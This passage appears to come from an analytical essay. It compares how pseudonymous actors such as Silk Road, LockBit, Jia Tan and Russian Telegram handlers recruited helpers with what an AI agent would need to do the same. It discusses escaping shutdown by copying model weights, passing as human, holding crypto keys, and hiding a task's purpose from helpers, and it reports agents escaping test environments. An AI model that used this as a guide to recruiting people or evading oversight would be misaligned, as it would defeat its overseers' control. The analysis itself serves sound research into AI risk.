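The handlers offer quick money for small jobs. One handler, "Andrii", paid recruits in Poland $50 each, according to NGL.media's *Puppets from the Telegram* (2024), while United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, mentions €400 for painting graffiti. It adds that recruits often receive part of the fee beforehand to build trust. This advance is about the only thing a recruit can check. He may not know whom he is working for. According to Security Outlines' *The Digital Frontline*, a 17-year-old whom Ukraine detained in July 2025 had passed on military information without knowing that it was going to Russian military intelligence.

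Recruiters look for people who are already inclined to say yes. *Putin's secret terror in Germany* (Urbancik, 2025) reported that German intelligence believes recruiters watch pro-Kremlin channels for candidates. One 17-year-old got a message from a recruiter less than half an hour after posting that he wanted remote work. Many news stories feature teenagers, but *Russia's low-level agents*, a study of 145 recruits between 2022 and 2025, found that the recruits were mostly men in their mid-thirties.

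Handlers also have people on the ground. "Andrii" sent his payments through one local recruit. The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026) reports that former recruiters for the Wagner mercenary group, who used to sign up fighters in poor Russian regions, now look for Europeans who need money. So what looks like recruitment by text message depends partly on experienced professionals and on a state that pays them.

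Since the recruits don't know who employs them, the handlers can hardly expect loyalty and have to pay for each job. The handlers probably don't mind, because the recruits bear most of the danger. In OCCRP's *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'*, a source in one German security agency calls such agents "cheap, fast and safe". The campaign has not ended, and in February 2026 ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* added 41 incidents to its earlier count.

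### Six factors against six cases

These histories suggest six possible reasons why people helped. In the table, an intermediary is someone who dealt with the outside world for the actor and provided a real name or a physical presence. "Partly" means the factor was weak or applied only to some helpers.

| Factor | Nakamoto | Silk Road | LockBit | Q | Jia Tan | Telegram handlers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
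| A product that strangers could check | Yes: open code | Partly: only on delivery | Partly: software, but not earnings | No: predictions failed | Yes: ordinary changes, though not the backdoor | Partly: advance payment |
| A lasting name with a key or track record | Yes: record | Yes: key and record | Yes: record | Partly: insecure code, several writers | Yes: record | Little sign of one |
| Escrow or shared income | Partly: helpers could own coins | Yes: both | Partly: shared income, no escrow | No | No | No: flat fees |
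| A community that already wanted it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: one maintainer who needed help | Partly: people short of money or pro-Kremlin |
| Named or embodied intermediaries | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Helpers assumed that a human was there | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

A "No" in this table means that an actor succeeded without the factor, so that kind of success does not require it. A "Yes" is much weaker evidence that the factor matters, because the table includes only successes, and the failures may have had the factor just as often.

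If a share *s* of the successes and a share *f* of the failures had some factor, then having it multiplies the odds of success by *s*/*f*. Five of the six successes had intermediaries, so *s* is about 0.83. If half of all failed attempts also had them, having intermediaries would multiply the odds by 0.83/0.5, or about 1.7, which turns a chance of one in 1,000 into roughly one in 600. If 83% of the failures had them, having them would not change the odds. Nobody knows *f* for any row of the table.

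### A product that strangers can check

Q succeeded without a working product, so allegiance doesn't depend on one. It looks more important for money and joint work. Nakamoto's Bitcoin had a program people could run, unlike the earlier proposals b-money and bit gold.

Checking only covers what people look at. Collin could see that Jia Tan's ordinary changes were sound, but he couldn't tell from them whether the later ones would be. A helpful record can even make people less careful, which gives someone planning a betrayal a reason to build one.

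This is probably the factor an AI could most easily acquire. Correct code is correct whoever wrote it, so the AI would need the skill to produce useful work and a place to submit it. But the work has to be quick to check. A volunteer with little time cannot read hundreds of contributions, and since 2024 some maintainers may want to know more about a new contributor than Collin did.

### A lasting name

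The Telegram handlers need little more than a username, probably because the recruit trusts them only to pay a small fee, some of which he may already have. The other five actors all wanted people to come back, and all used a recognisable name. For Q, being recognisable mattered more than having a secure identity, since followers accepted messages that may have come from several authors.

Research on drug markets gives a rough idea of what a good reputation is worth. Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017), in *Order without Law*, studied Silk Road's sellers and argued that a market can have order even when traders have no social ties or institutions behind them. Sellers with better ratings charged more and sold faster, according to NSCR, a Dutch crime research institute. But Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie (2025), in *The Risk Creates the Reward*, point out that later results differ. In one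 meta-analysis, about 41% of studies found that a good reputation had no effect on prices or lowered them.

Holtkamp and colleagues studied 10,465 exchanges on Silk Road 3.1, a later market, and found that ratings mattered more for drugs such as heroin than for prescription pills. Buyers can recognise a pharmaceutical company's pill from a photograph but can't tell what is in a bag of powder that way, so reputation seems to matter most where buyers cannot check the product. They also cite research in which reputation matters most to first-time buyers and stops mattering once buyer and seller know each other, which is consistent with reputation helping strangers win over other strangers.

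To have a lasting name, an AI would need to remember its dealings between sessions and behave consistently enough that people recognise it. It would also need a signing key that nobody else can use, because a signature proves only that whoever signed the message had the key. Ulbricht kept his key on his own laptop, but an AI runs on computers that other people control, and those people could copy the key and sign messages as the AI.

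### Escrow and shared income

Silk Road alone used escrow, which works only while people trust the operator who holds the money. Silk Road and LockBit clearly shared income, and Bitcoin did so more loosely, since early helpers could hold coins. Q and Jia Tan shared no income and found helpers who expected no pay.

LockBit's method is the more interesting one for an AI because the helper receives the money first and passes on a share, so he doesn't need to know anything about the other party, including whether it is human. An AI could offer the same terms in a lawful business if it had something that earned money for its partners and a digital wallet to receive its share. Without such a source of income, it would need money of its own to pay helpers in advance, as the Telegram handlers partly do.

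### People who already want it

All six actors found people who already wanted something like what they offered, although Jia Tan needed only one such person, and the handlers' recruits may simply have needed cash. The clearest test comes from Silk Road itself. In March 2012 the site moved its weapons listings to a sister site, the Armory, which ran on similar infrastructure. The Armory closed five months later, reportedly for lack of business. The two sites had much the same system and the same operators' reputation, so a lack of demand is the likeliest reason why one failed while the other grew. (Shipping a gun is also riskier than posting a few pills, so other explanations are possible.)

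Explaining success by demand is circular unless the demand was visible beforehand, because somebody must have wanted anything that succeeded. In most of these cases it was visible. Malmi was on an anti-state forum before he wrote to Nakamoto, people were posting as government insiders on 4chan before Q appeared, and drug buyers existed before Silk Road.

An AI would need to find such people and reach them where they already gather. Software can read far more forums than a person can, and the Telegram recruiters show how fast an offer can follow a public request for work. But like Nakamoto and Q, the AI would depend on people wanting, at that moment, something it could supply.

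### Intermediaries

Five of the six actors relied on someone who used a real name or could act in person when their project involved an institution or a physical object. Malmi had the PayPal account, Collin had authority over XZ, and Silk Road's sellers mailed the parcels. LockBit is the exception, which makes sense because its affiliates could do all their work online.

Two of these intermediaries came to the actor. Malmi wrote first, and Q's promoters apparently took up the messages on their own. This suggests that the offer first attracts a few enthusiasts, and one of them then lends their name. An AI would need at least one such person to deal with anyone who insists on a name or a physical presence. AI agents usually start with a sponsor, the person or company whose accounts, contracts and legal identity the agent uses. Unlike Malmi, a sponsor can normally also switch the agent off.

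An AI would also need to check what its intermediaries did. Ulbricht could test code and read ratings from his laptop, but when he paid $650,000 for action in the physical world, he received only a message and a photograph. Anyone who hires strangers from a distance has this problem, and an AI would have it with every physical task unless it had sensors or a second person on the spot.

### What six cases cannot separate

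Six factors that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways. Six cases can cover at most six of them, so most comparisons that would isolate one factor are missing. Product and reputation are especially hard to separate, because Jia Tan's reputation consisted entirely of changes that Collin had checked, and Nakamoto's largely of a program that worked. Demand is just as hard to separate from money in the LockBit case, since money is what affiliates wanted. All six actors were probably also skilled, lucky or well funded in ways the table leaves out.

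The last row is the most troublesome. Nobody seems to have suspected that Nakamoto, Jia Tan or the rest might be a program. Q's followers believed in a senior official, and the invented complainers on the XZ mailing list worked only if Collin took them for real users. Securelist, a security firm's publication, describes the XZ attack as relying on "fictitious human identity interactions". The Telegram case is a little less certain. When OCCRP's reporters contacted an account called "Privet Bot" (*privet* is Russian for "hi"), officials from four security agencies said that the conversation closely resembled real recruitment. Some people may not have expected a person behind an account with "bot" in its name. But OCCRP found no sabotage case linked to that account, so we can't use it to learn whether recruits minded dealing with a possible program.

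Among humans, this assumption cannot explain why some succeeded and others failed, because the failures benefited from it too, so *s* and *f* in the formula above are both close to one. The assumption could still be necessary for success. An AI could acquire the other factors by doing good work, keeping a steady name and finding partners. For this one, it would need either to pass for a human or to find people willing to help a machine knowingly, and none of the six cases shows how many such people there are.

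## What changes without a body, a legal identity or the risk of arrest?

Ross Ulbricht first stocked Silk Road with hallucinogenic mushrooms he had grown himself, and a programmer friend helped him with the code. So even the operator of an anonymous market relied at first on his own physical work and an existing friendship. The other pseudonymous actors presumably had things to fall back on too, such as a passport, a bank account, a rented room or a relative who would lend them money. They could also abandon their pseudonyms. Nakamoto stopped writing in 2011, and whoever was behind the name could carry on with an ordinary life.

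An AI agent has no bank card, postal address or people willing to do it favours, so its sponsor supplies them. Somebody must also pay for its computing time, so a project that earns nothing for a year will stop unless the sponsor is patient. But storing a program costs almost nothing, so an AI could resume a project after a gap that would have forced a person to find another job.

Friends and family also help after things go wrong. Ulbricht's mother campaigned for years for his release, and Donald Trump promised it at a libertarian convention eight months before pardoning him. People may speak up for an AI as well. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days because users protested. But those users only had to send a few messages to ask for a product they missed.

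### What the law lets an AI do

Under present law an AI is somebody's property. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains how this affects an AI that tries to make a deal. The AI cannot write an enforceable contract, so a person who agrees to work for it can walk away without penalty. The AI's owner may take anything the deal earns, forbid further deals or delete the system. The owner can also promise the AI a share and then break the promise.

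A deal made through an AI can still bind the person or company using it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a binding contract for its user without anyone reviewing it. A supplier who takes an order from a firm's purchasing software can therefore sue the firm.

Legal responsibility is harder to assign when it's unclear who stands behind an AI agent. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* discusses RentAHuman, a site where AI agents post small jobs and pay people to do them. An unpaid worker might have a claim against the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, or the platform, and one of these might also count as the worker's employer. European courts have disagreed about whether Uber's drivers are independent contractors, and the commentary argues that the case for employment grows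 stronger the more exactly software specifies the work.

Payment also depends on identity, because banks must check who their customers are, and an AI has no date of birth or identity document. RentAHuman uses ordinary cards and bank transfers, so each payment comes from a person's or company's account. Helpers face checks too. When the Iranian lawyer registered, the site replied that its paid tasks were not available in Iran.

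Cryptocurrency avoids much of this. Whoever generates a secret key can receive coins at the matching address, and the network does not check who or what holds the key. An AI could pay a programmer in bitcoin or rent a server from a company that accepts it. The checks return when someone converts coins into ordinary money, because exchanges that follow anti-money-laundering rules ask for identity documents. Most landlords, tax offices and employees don't take coins, so the AI needs a sponsor or go-between to pay them.

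The startup ClawBank claims to have solved this. According to Claw Times, it says its AI agent, Manfred, owns a limited liability company and can convert cryptocurrency and move the money to an account. But banks normally ask which people own or control a company before they open an account for it.

### Companies with nobody in charge

Legal systems already give rights to juridical persons, such as companies, as well as to natural persons, who are human beings. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), most juridical persons are groups of human actors, but a state could give AI systems some kind of legal personality, and other states would probably recognise it.

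Some American scholars think that ordinary company law already allows nearly the same thing. *Human Indignity* (2018) cites Shawn Bayern's work, along with Lynn LoPucki's claim that anyone can give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of a limited liability company. The company owns the property and signs the contracts, and the algorithm decides what the company does. In the purest version, the human members then leave the company without any members. An Oxford Law Blogs argument (2019) treats that last step as almost a formality. US law permits companies with a single member, so "it would take only one cooperating human being" to put software in charge. An AI that wants a legal identity would then first have to persuade one person to help, and to keep helping or at least not interfere.

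Delaware, where most large American companies have their legal home, may offer a more official route to a legal identity. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, with an AI agent running its daily business. The AIC could own property, take on obligations, and sue or be sued in its own name, but it could not go into banking. Its single member, a person or another company, would have to keep it funded, and would owe its debts only after failing to do so or using it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. The AIC would have to log its activities and tell everyone it deals with that it is a test entity, and officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), the bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027.

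The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the plan's proponents have a stake in it. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads work on the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez, the Secretary of State, would sit on the committee that admits companies. Critics mostly worry about liability. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote that the plan could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Patibanda-Sanchez denies trying to shield anyone. WHYY's *Not putting brakes on* quotes her as saying the aim is to define "where exactly liability lands".

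Argentina's government has gone further in its rhetoric, with a bill that would create a "non-human corporation" that needs no shareholders. But even the most autonomous version would require a human representative for acts that need a signature, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). It would also require a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation and, where money-laundering rules apply, a human compliance officer. An AI under this law would still depend on a few people who had agreed to take responsibility for it.

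Other legislatures are trying to deny AI a legal identity. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve US states that declare AI non-conscious, ban legal personhood for it or do something related. Four have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood, according to AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024). The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) calls such laws premature because they permanently settle a question that researchers are still studying. It's unclear how they would affect a Delaware AIC, since the legal person there is the company and the AI is its manager.

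Giving the rights to a company, which has a registered name and address, also avoids a practical difficulty. As *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) observes, even a single instance of an AI may draw on servers in several cities or countries, so it would be hard to say which thing had become a legal person.

All of these routes require the AI or its sponsor to identify itself. An AIC would have to disclose what it is in every deal, whereas a pseudonymous actor gained cooperation while concealing their identity.

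### Why anyone would want to be sued

Textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. The economist Thomas Schelling explained that this right is valuable even before anything goes wrong, because a party that can be sued can borrow money and expect others to believe its promises to pay.

Suppose an AI without a sponsor asks a designer to build a website. The work will take $3,000 worth of her time, and the AI promises $4,000 on delivery. If *q* is the probability that it pays, her expected payment is $4,000 × *q*, so she should accept only if *q* is above 75%.

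Now suppose that the client is a company with money in the bank, and that if it doesn't pay, she can sue and recover $2,800 on average, after allowing for legal costs and the chance of losing. She can now expect $4,000 × *q* + $2,800 × (1 − *q*), which is more than $3,000 when *q* is above one in six, so it could make sense for her to take the job even if the client will probably cheat her. The company also has less reason to cheat her, because she can sue.

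In Salib and Goldstein's model of the client's side of such a bargain, each party ends up with 1 if there is no deal and 3 if both keep their word. A client who takes the help and doesn't pay gets 5 and leaves the helper with 0. If the helper has to act first, the client therefore does better by not paying. The helper can foresee this and refuses, so both are left with 1. When a court can enforce the contract, cheating leaves each with only 2, so the client prefers to pay and the helper can safely begin.

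The right to be sued is not enough, because a designer who wins a case against a client with no money gets nothing. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) discusses a proposal to let AIs hold assets so that courts could punish them financially, as they do corporations. Delaware's funding requirement serves the same purpose. Salib and Goldstein add that an AI's contract rights would mean little if anyone could simply take what it earned, so it would need property rights. They also think it would need the right to sue people who damage it, because offers from people who could destroy it with impunity would be closer to threats.

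But hardly anyone could have sued the pseudonymous actors either. A dealer cheated by Dread Pirate Roberts had no court to go to, and neither did a cheated LockBit affiliate. So an AI without a legal identity is in roughly the same position as these actors, and it could copy their substitutes for legal enforcement, such as escrow, advance payment and a good reputation.

LockBit also shows how unreliable an unenforceable promise can be. Its victims paid for working decryption software and for the deletion of stolen files. The National Crime Agency found that the software sometimes failed and that the gang did not routinely delete the files. After an attack on a children's hospital in 2022, LockBitSupp apologised and said he had expelled the affiliate responsible, but the affiliate stayed and built 127 attacks. The victims paid under duress, so this was not cooperation, but they too had to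 pay before they knew whether the promises would be kept.

A hidden human, unlike an AI, can reveal who he is and then sign a contract in his own name or pledge his house for a loan. An AI with a publicly identified sponsor is better placed than a human who stays hidden, because the designer can sue the sponsor. But she then relies on the sponsor's honesty and solvency, and the sponsor may switch the agent off halfway through the job.

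Some bargains work without courts if the parties divide them into small steps. Suppose the designer splits her job into ten parts, each taking $300 worth of her time and paying $400. If the AI disappears, she loses at most $300, and after three payments she has earned enough profit to cover that. The method works poorly when the helper can't divide the risk, as when an employee leaks a confidential file and takes most of the risk at once.

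Salib and Goldstein rely on repeated small deals to keep humans and advanced AIs from attacking each other. They think a treaty not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. In their model, a party that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 once and trade ends. Peaceful trade gives each side 3 per round, which adds up to more than 5,000 after 1,667 rounds.

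They leave out the fact that people value later gains less, and suggest that including it would generally just require more rounds. That is not always true, because the total value of trading forever is then limited. If each round is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, the total is 3 divided by that fraction, which exceeds 5,000 only when the fraction is below 0.06%. Parties who trade daily meet this condition if they value gains a year away at about 80% of today's or more, which seems easy enough. Parties who trade monthly must value those gains at over 99% of today's. An AI that expects its maker to replace it within months would probably value distant trade very little, so the prospect of future business gives its partners less assurance.

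Some people who also want to make deals with AIs have criticized the proposal. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* expresses doubt that giving AIs legal personhood and standing is "desirable or feasible".

### What the fear of arrest costs

Ulbricht made millions in bitcoin from Silk Road but lived in a rented room in San Francisco, where he told his housemates that his name was Josh. Nakamoto has never visibly spent his fortune, perhaps because moving the coins would give investigators something to trace. A person hiding from the police can't safely hire an accountant, sign an office lease or go on television to answer an accusation. The risk of being identified and arrested limited what successful pseudonymous actors could do with what they gained.

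Ulbricht lost his freedom and his market at the same time. FBI agents arrested him in a public library while he was logged in to the site, and they got his records and signing key from his open laptop. He was pardoned after more than eleven years in custody, but he did not get the market back.

In May 2024 American prosecutors publicly named Dmitry Khoroshev as the alleged leader of LockBit and charged him with 26 offences, but he remains free. Krebs on Security reported that he lives in the Russian city of Voronezh, and Russia does not extradite its citizens. Britain, the United States and Australia also froze his assets and banned him from travelling. Such sanctions require a named target, and they make it legally risky for victims in those countries to pay him.

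LockBit's decline began with the police operation in February, before the public knew his name. On the day he was named, the National Crime Agency reported that active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and monthly attacks in Britain by 73% since that operation. *Inside LockBit* (2025) reports that the gang relaunched and stayed active through 2024, although its revenue dropped by almost 80%. A leaked LockBit database contains details of affiliates and victims from December 2024 to April 2025. Some criminals therefore kept working with him after he was named, perhaps because he was still free to run the service.

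An AI can't be sent to prison, so it doesn't need to live in a rented room under a false name to avoid arrest. Critics of Argentina's bill see this as a danger because the threat of prosecution, which restrains human executives, would do little to restrain an algorithm. It's less clear how this should affect someone deciding whether to help an AI.

A partner who can't go to prison can't shorten a sentence by informing, which gives someone considering a crime one reason to prefer an AI. Ulbricht's programmer friend testified against him under an agreement with prosecutors. But an AI's records may be more damaging than an informer's testimony, because the company that runs the AI may have stored every message, and a court can order the company to hand them over. Some journalists have gone to jail rather than name a source. An AI can't do that, and the people who could refuse on its behalf may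 never have met the source.

Partners in crime also trust each other partly because each could ruin the other. A helper can threaten to report an AI to the company that runs it, which may work if the AI wants to keep running, but only the helper can go to prison. The Telegram recruits already face prison alone while working for handlers they will never meet, some of them for very small fees. People who commit crimes for a living would probably want a partner who shares the risk.

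An AI might also avoid the problem by not telling its helpers what their work is for. JURIST describes how an agent could track somebody's movements by having one worker note when a person leaves a building and another note which car is parked outside a different address. Criminal liability generally depends on intent, knowledge or recklessness, so workers who each see one harmless errand may face little legal risk. The risk then falls on whoever gave the agent its instructions, though a prosecutor would struggle if the agent had come up with the errands itself and its user could not have predicted them. A pseudonymous human could split up a job the same way, but he would have to plan it himself and take the blame if the police found him.

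### Who can switch it off

An AI risks being shut down rather than captured in the ordinary sense. Salib and Goldstein note that humans own all the computers, so an AI can run only where a person or company lets it, or where it has broken in.

How easily people can stop an agent depends on where its model runs. Most agents use a model running on an AI company's servers. If the company closes the account, the agent can no longer work out what to do, even if its notes and cryptocurrency are stored elsewhere. An agent can also use an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. A hosting company can still shut that agent down, but it could be restarted on another company's machines from a copy of its notes and keys, if somebody pays for them.

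A Vox article on the work of Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes a more alarming possibility. A hypothetical rogue AI might copy itself to every server it could reach, and stopping it might then mean shutting down large parts of the internet. Current models already run in several data centres, but that gives little protection when one company controls them all and can stop every copy. An AI would first have to get its model, a very large file, onto computers outside the company's control. The largest models also need expensive specialised chips, whose owners expect payment.

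Several times in 2026, AI agents got out of their test environments and reached systems belonging to others. The companies responsible noticed some breaches within days, but others came to light months later. Once they knew, companies stopped the agents and in some cases paused training or testing for weeks. This suggests that finding a misbehaving agent takes longer than stopping it. But these agents ran on computers that their makers controlled, so the incidents are weak evidence about agents on rented machines elsewhere. They also leave out any agents that were never found.

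Police had to find LockBit's affiliates one at a time, while a company that withdraws a model stops every agent that depends on it, including agents that have done nothing wrong. But someone can restart a stopped agent from its stored files years later with its memory intact.

### Where these differences matter

The effect on an AI's chances depends on what it asks for. The table compares it with an equally skilled human who stays hidden.

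| Kind of help | No legal identity | No offline life | No prison, but others can shut it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid one-off tasks | Little effect | Hurts if nobody can check the work on the spot | Little effect |
| Money given or invested | Hurts for loans and shares, little effect on donations | Hurts: no savings or house to fall back on | Hurts: a shutdown can strand the money |
| Sustained joint work | Helps if an open sponsor signs, little effect otherwise | Hurts while a project earns nothing | Mixed: no arrest, but its model may disappear |
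| Help that puts the helper at risk | Little effect | Hurts: it can't shelter a helper | Mostly hurts: the helper faces prison alone |
| Allegiance | Little effect | Hurts: no old friends to vouch for it | Mixed |

If an AI holds the only key to a wallet and the hosting company deletes the agent, nobody can recover the coins. The same happens when a pseudonymous human dies without sharing his key, but people die less often than companies close accounts. An investor could reduce the risk by asking that someone else hold a second key, though that person could then block the AI's payments.

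Loans and shares are harder for an AI to raise than gifts. A lender wants a borrower who will still owe the debt next year. A pseudonymous human could become one by revealing his name, but an AI with no legal identity could not. Donors require much less, so an AI can raise gifts if people like the cause and believe the money will reach it.

The effect on allegiance is mixed because movements respond differently to losing a leader. Police can't jail an AI, and followers might admire one that seems beyond the reach of the state. But a company can quickly silence an AI, whereas a jailed human leader can still write letters and receive visitors. QAnon carried on after Q stopped posting, so switching off an AI might not end a movement it started.

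## Do people help less when they know they are dealing with an AI?

People who accepted Jia Tan's code or bought from Silk Road had no reason to doubt that they were dealing with a person. An openly artificial agent can't rely on that assumption. Economists and psychologists have tried to measure how this affects cooperation, mostly by paying people to play games with partners they believe to be human or artificial. Many of these experiments find a machine penalty, meaning that people cooperate less when they believe their partner is a machine. The size of the penalty varies a great deal, and some recent experiments find none.

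### Measuring the penalty

A common test is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and the combination decides how many points each gets. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, used these payoffs and turned the points into cash:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 3, partner gets 3 | You get 0, partner gets 5 |
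| You defect | You get 5, partner gets 0 | You get 1, partner gets 1 |

Defecting earns a player more points whatever the partner does (5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects), but if both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. A player who cooperates is therefore giving up points to benefit the partner, or betting that the partner will cooperate in return in a later round.

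To test whether people treat a partner differently when they think it is a machine, researchers keep the partner's behaviour the same and change only what they tell participants about it. Jiang and colleagues had 30 people play 50 rounds against each of three opponents, described as a human, a program following fixed rules, and a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. All three were actually the same LLM. Participants cooperated in 54% of rounds with the supposed human and about 48% with each supposed machine. This is only a rough estimate because the study had just 30 participants, all under the age of 30, and the men accounted for most of the gap.

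In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, and told them either the truth or a lie about which it was. The bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing a bot, according to the review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026).

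The penalty varies with the kind of behaviour. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, combined 146 studies in which the AI and human partners performed equally well. They express each gap as *g*, roughly the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. For prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money with someone who has no say, *g* was −0.65 across nine studies. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average person dealing with a machine was less generous than about 74% of the people dealing with a human.

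Trust hardly differed between human and AI partners, with *g* = −0.02 when participants had to rely on their partner or take a risk. For choices in economic games where players had to anticipate each other's moves, *g* was −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. So people seem to rely on a machine about as readily as on a person, but they give it less. Zhou and colleagues collected their studies in February 2024, so their analysis leaves out most experiments with recent LLMs.

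### Worse terms rather than refusal

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people in the United States bargain in groups of three over 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. A point was worth 25.5p at the start of each round and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes, so players had a reason to agree quickly. Each group played ten rounds, and one round, chosen at random, determined a bonus of up to £3.06. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was human, and nobody knew their own label.

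In groups with both labels, "AI" players earned about 73p a round and "Human" players about 88p, a gap of 18%. "AI" players still joined the final agreement in 83.5% of rounds, against 88.2% for "Human" players, and the researchers attribute 71% of the gap to the smaller shares "AI" players got when they were included. When "Human" players faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the "Human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The gap hardly changed over the ten rounds.

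People made every move, so the behavior of real AI systems cannot explain the result. Nearly a third of those who joined a group dropped out or failed a check, which could have distorted the figures if it happened more often with one label. Taken at face value, though, the result suggests that an agent that disclosed it was an AI would often get a deal but have to offer more for the same help.

Two of the same researchers found no penalty for the AI label in a different game. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put 236 participants in groups of three people and one bot, and labelled the bot as either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, every player got 100 tokens, worth a little under 7p, and decided how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by half and the four players split it equally. Each contributed token therefore returned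 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to its contributor.

The label changed contributions by less than 5 tokens out of 100. People mainly responded to how much the group had given in the previous round, and they tended to repeat what they had done before. Players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who had been generous. They also couldn't give less to the bot without giving less to the people. Mutzner and colleagues think this explains why the label made little difference, but they did not test it by revealing individual contributions.

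If they are right, people's willingness to help should depend on whom the help is for. Someone who improves a free program alongside an AI helps everyone who uses it, much like a player contributing to the common pot. Being asked for money by an AI is closer to the bargaining game, where a player decides how much to give a particular opponent.

### When people can talk to the machine

The pseudonymous actors won people over with words, so experiments that allow conversation are more relevant than those with silent partners. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people at two British university laboratories played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against the LLM GPT-5.2. They knew when their partner was an AI. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing.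 Participants earned 8p a point for one randomly chosen game and took home £14.89 on average, including £5 for turning up.

After each round there was an 80% chance that the game would continue, so it lasted five rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates until betrayed and then always defects, cooperating throughout earns an average of 30 × 5 = 150 points. Defecting from the start earns 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of the four further rounds expected, or 105 in total. Cooperating therefore earns more if each player expects the other to cooperate, and a conversation can create that expectation.

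Without any chat, participants cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. This rose to 84% with one chat before the first round, and to only 85% with a chat before every round. Participants who chatted before every round with another person cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI. That gap was marginally significant and had faded by the last three games. It may also be partly due to differences in setting, because the human pairs played at a different university and had less time to chat.

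The AI almost always began by cooperating and rarely defected first, so people were partly responding to a partner that behaved better than most humans. Anwar and Georgalos also didn't test pairs of humans playing without chat, so we can't tell whether the 49% already included a machine penalty. Their results do show that an openly artificial partner can win a lot of cooperation after a single conversation, at least when cooperating is in both sides' interest.

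Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. Their 1,152 participants met a new partner in each of ten rounds, so nobody could expect a favour to be returned. Participants exchanged messages with their partner before choosing, and they knew that the LLM agents were artificial. "Cooperative" agents tried to help their partner, "selfish" agents looked after themselves, and "fair" agents weighed both sides' interests while slightly favouring their own.

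Only the fair agents got as much cooperation as human partners did. The cooperative agents, which kept their promises, got about half a standard deviation less, and the selfish ones got less still. Many participants apparently saw a machine that was always kind as something to take advantage of. This is awkward for AI companies, whose assistants tend to resemble the cooperative agents more than the fair ones.

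Even the fair agents faced some of the penalty. Participants agreed to cooperate with them more often than with people but also broke those agreements more often, and the two differences roughly cancelled out. The broken promises might matter more in longer work, where promises must be kept for months.

### Buying advice from a machine

In some markets customers can't judge what they need, as when a garage says a car needs a new gearbox. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) builds a small version of such a market. Each customer has a serious or a minor problem with equal probability, and solving it is worth 10 points. An expert can see which problem the customer has, but may sell a cheap treatment that solves only minor problems. A customer who stays out of the market gets 1.6 points.

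A customer who expects every expert to sell the cheap treatment gets 10 points half the time, so a visit is worth 5 points minus the price. At a price of 3, the visit is worth 2 points, which is more than the customer gets by staying home. At a price of 4, it is worth 1 point, which is less. A customer who visits at a price of 4 or more must therefore trust the expert to some degree.

People were generally less willing to visit an LLM expert than a human one when experts were not liable for bad outcomes. This caution seems sensible, because the LLM experts earned considerably more than human experts at their customers' expense. The caution also fits the argument that a right to be sued makes a party easier to deal with.

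Erlei then let human experts hand their decisions over to an LLM and choose its goal. Many chose a goal that served the whole market rather than only themselves. When customers could see the goal, these experts took business from the selfish ones, and the market did better than an all-human one. A sponsor could likewise reveal an AI agent's goal by publishing its instructions, while a human actor has no way to publish his intentions. But customers would need assurance that the agent really runs on the published instructions, and Erlei suggests that this may require regulation.

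### Why people hold back

Guilt probably plays a large part. Yasseri and colleagues report that people are more willing to exploit machines than humans and feel less guilty about it. They distinguish between responding to what a partner does and feeling obliged to return a favour, and people can respond to a machine without feeling that obligation. In a 2021 study that Anwar and Georgalos describe, participants cooperated less with an AI than with a person even though they expected both to be equally cooperative, so doubt about whether the AI would cooperate can't explain the result.

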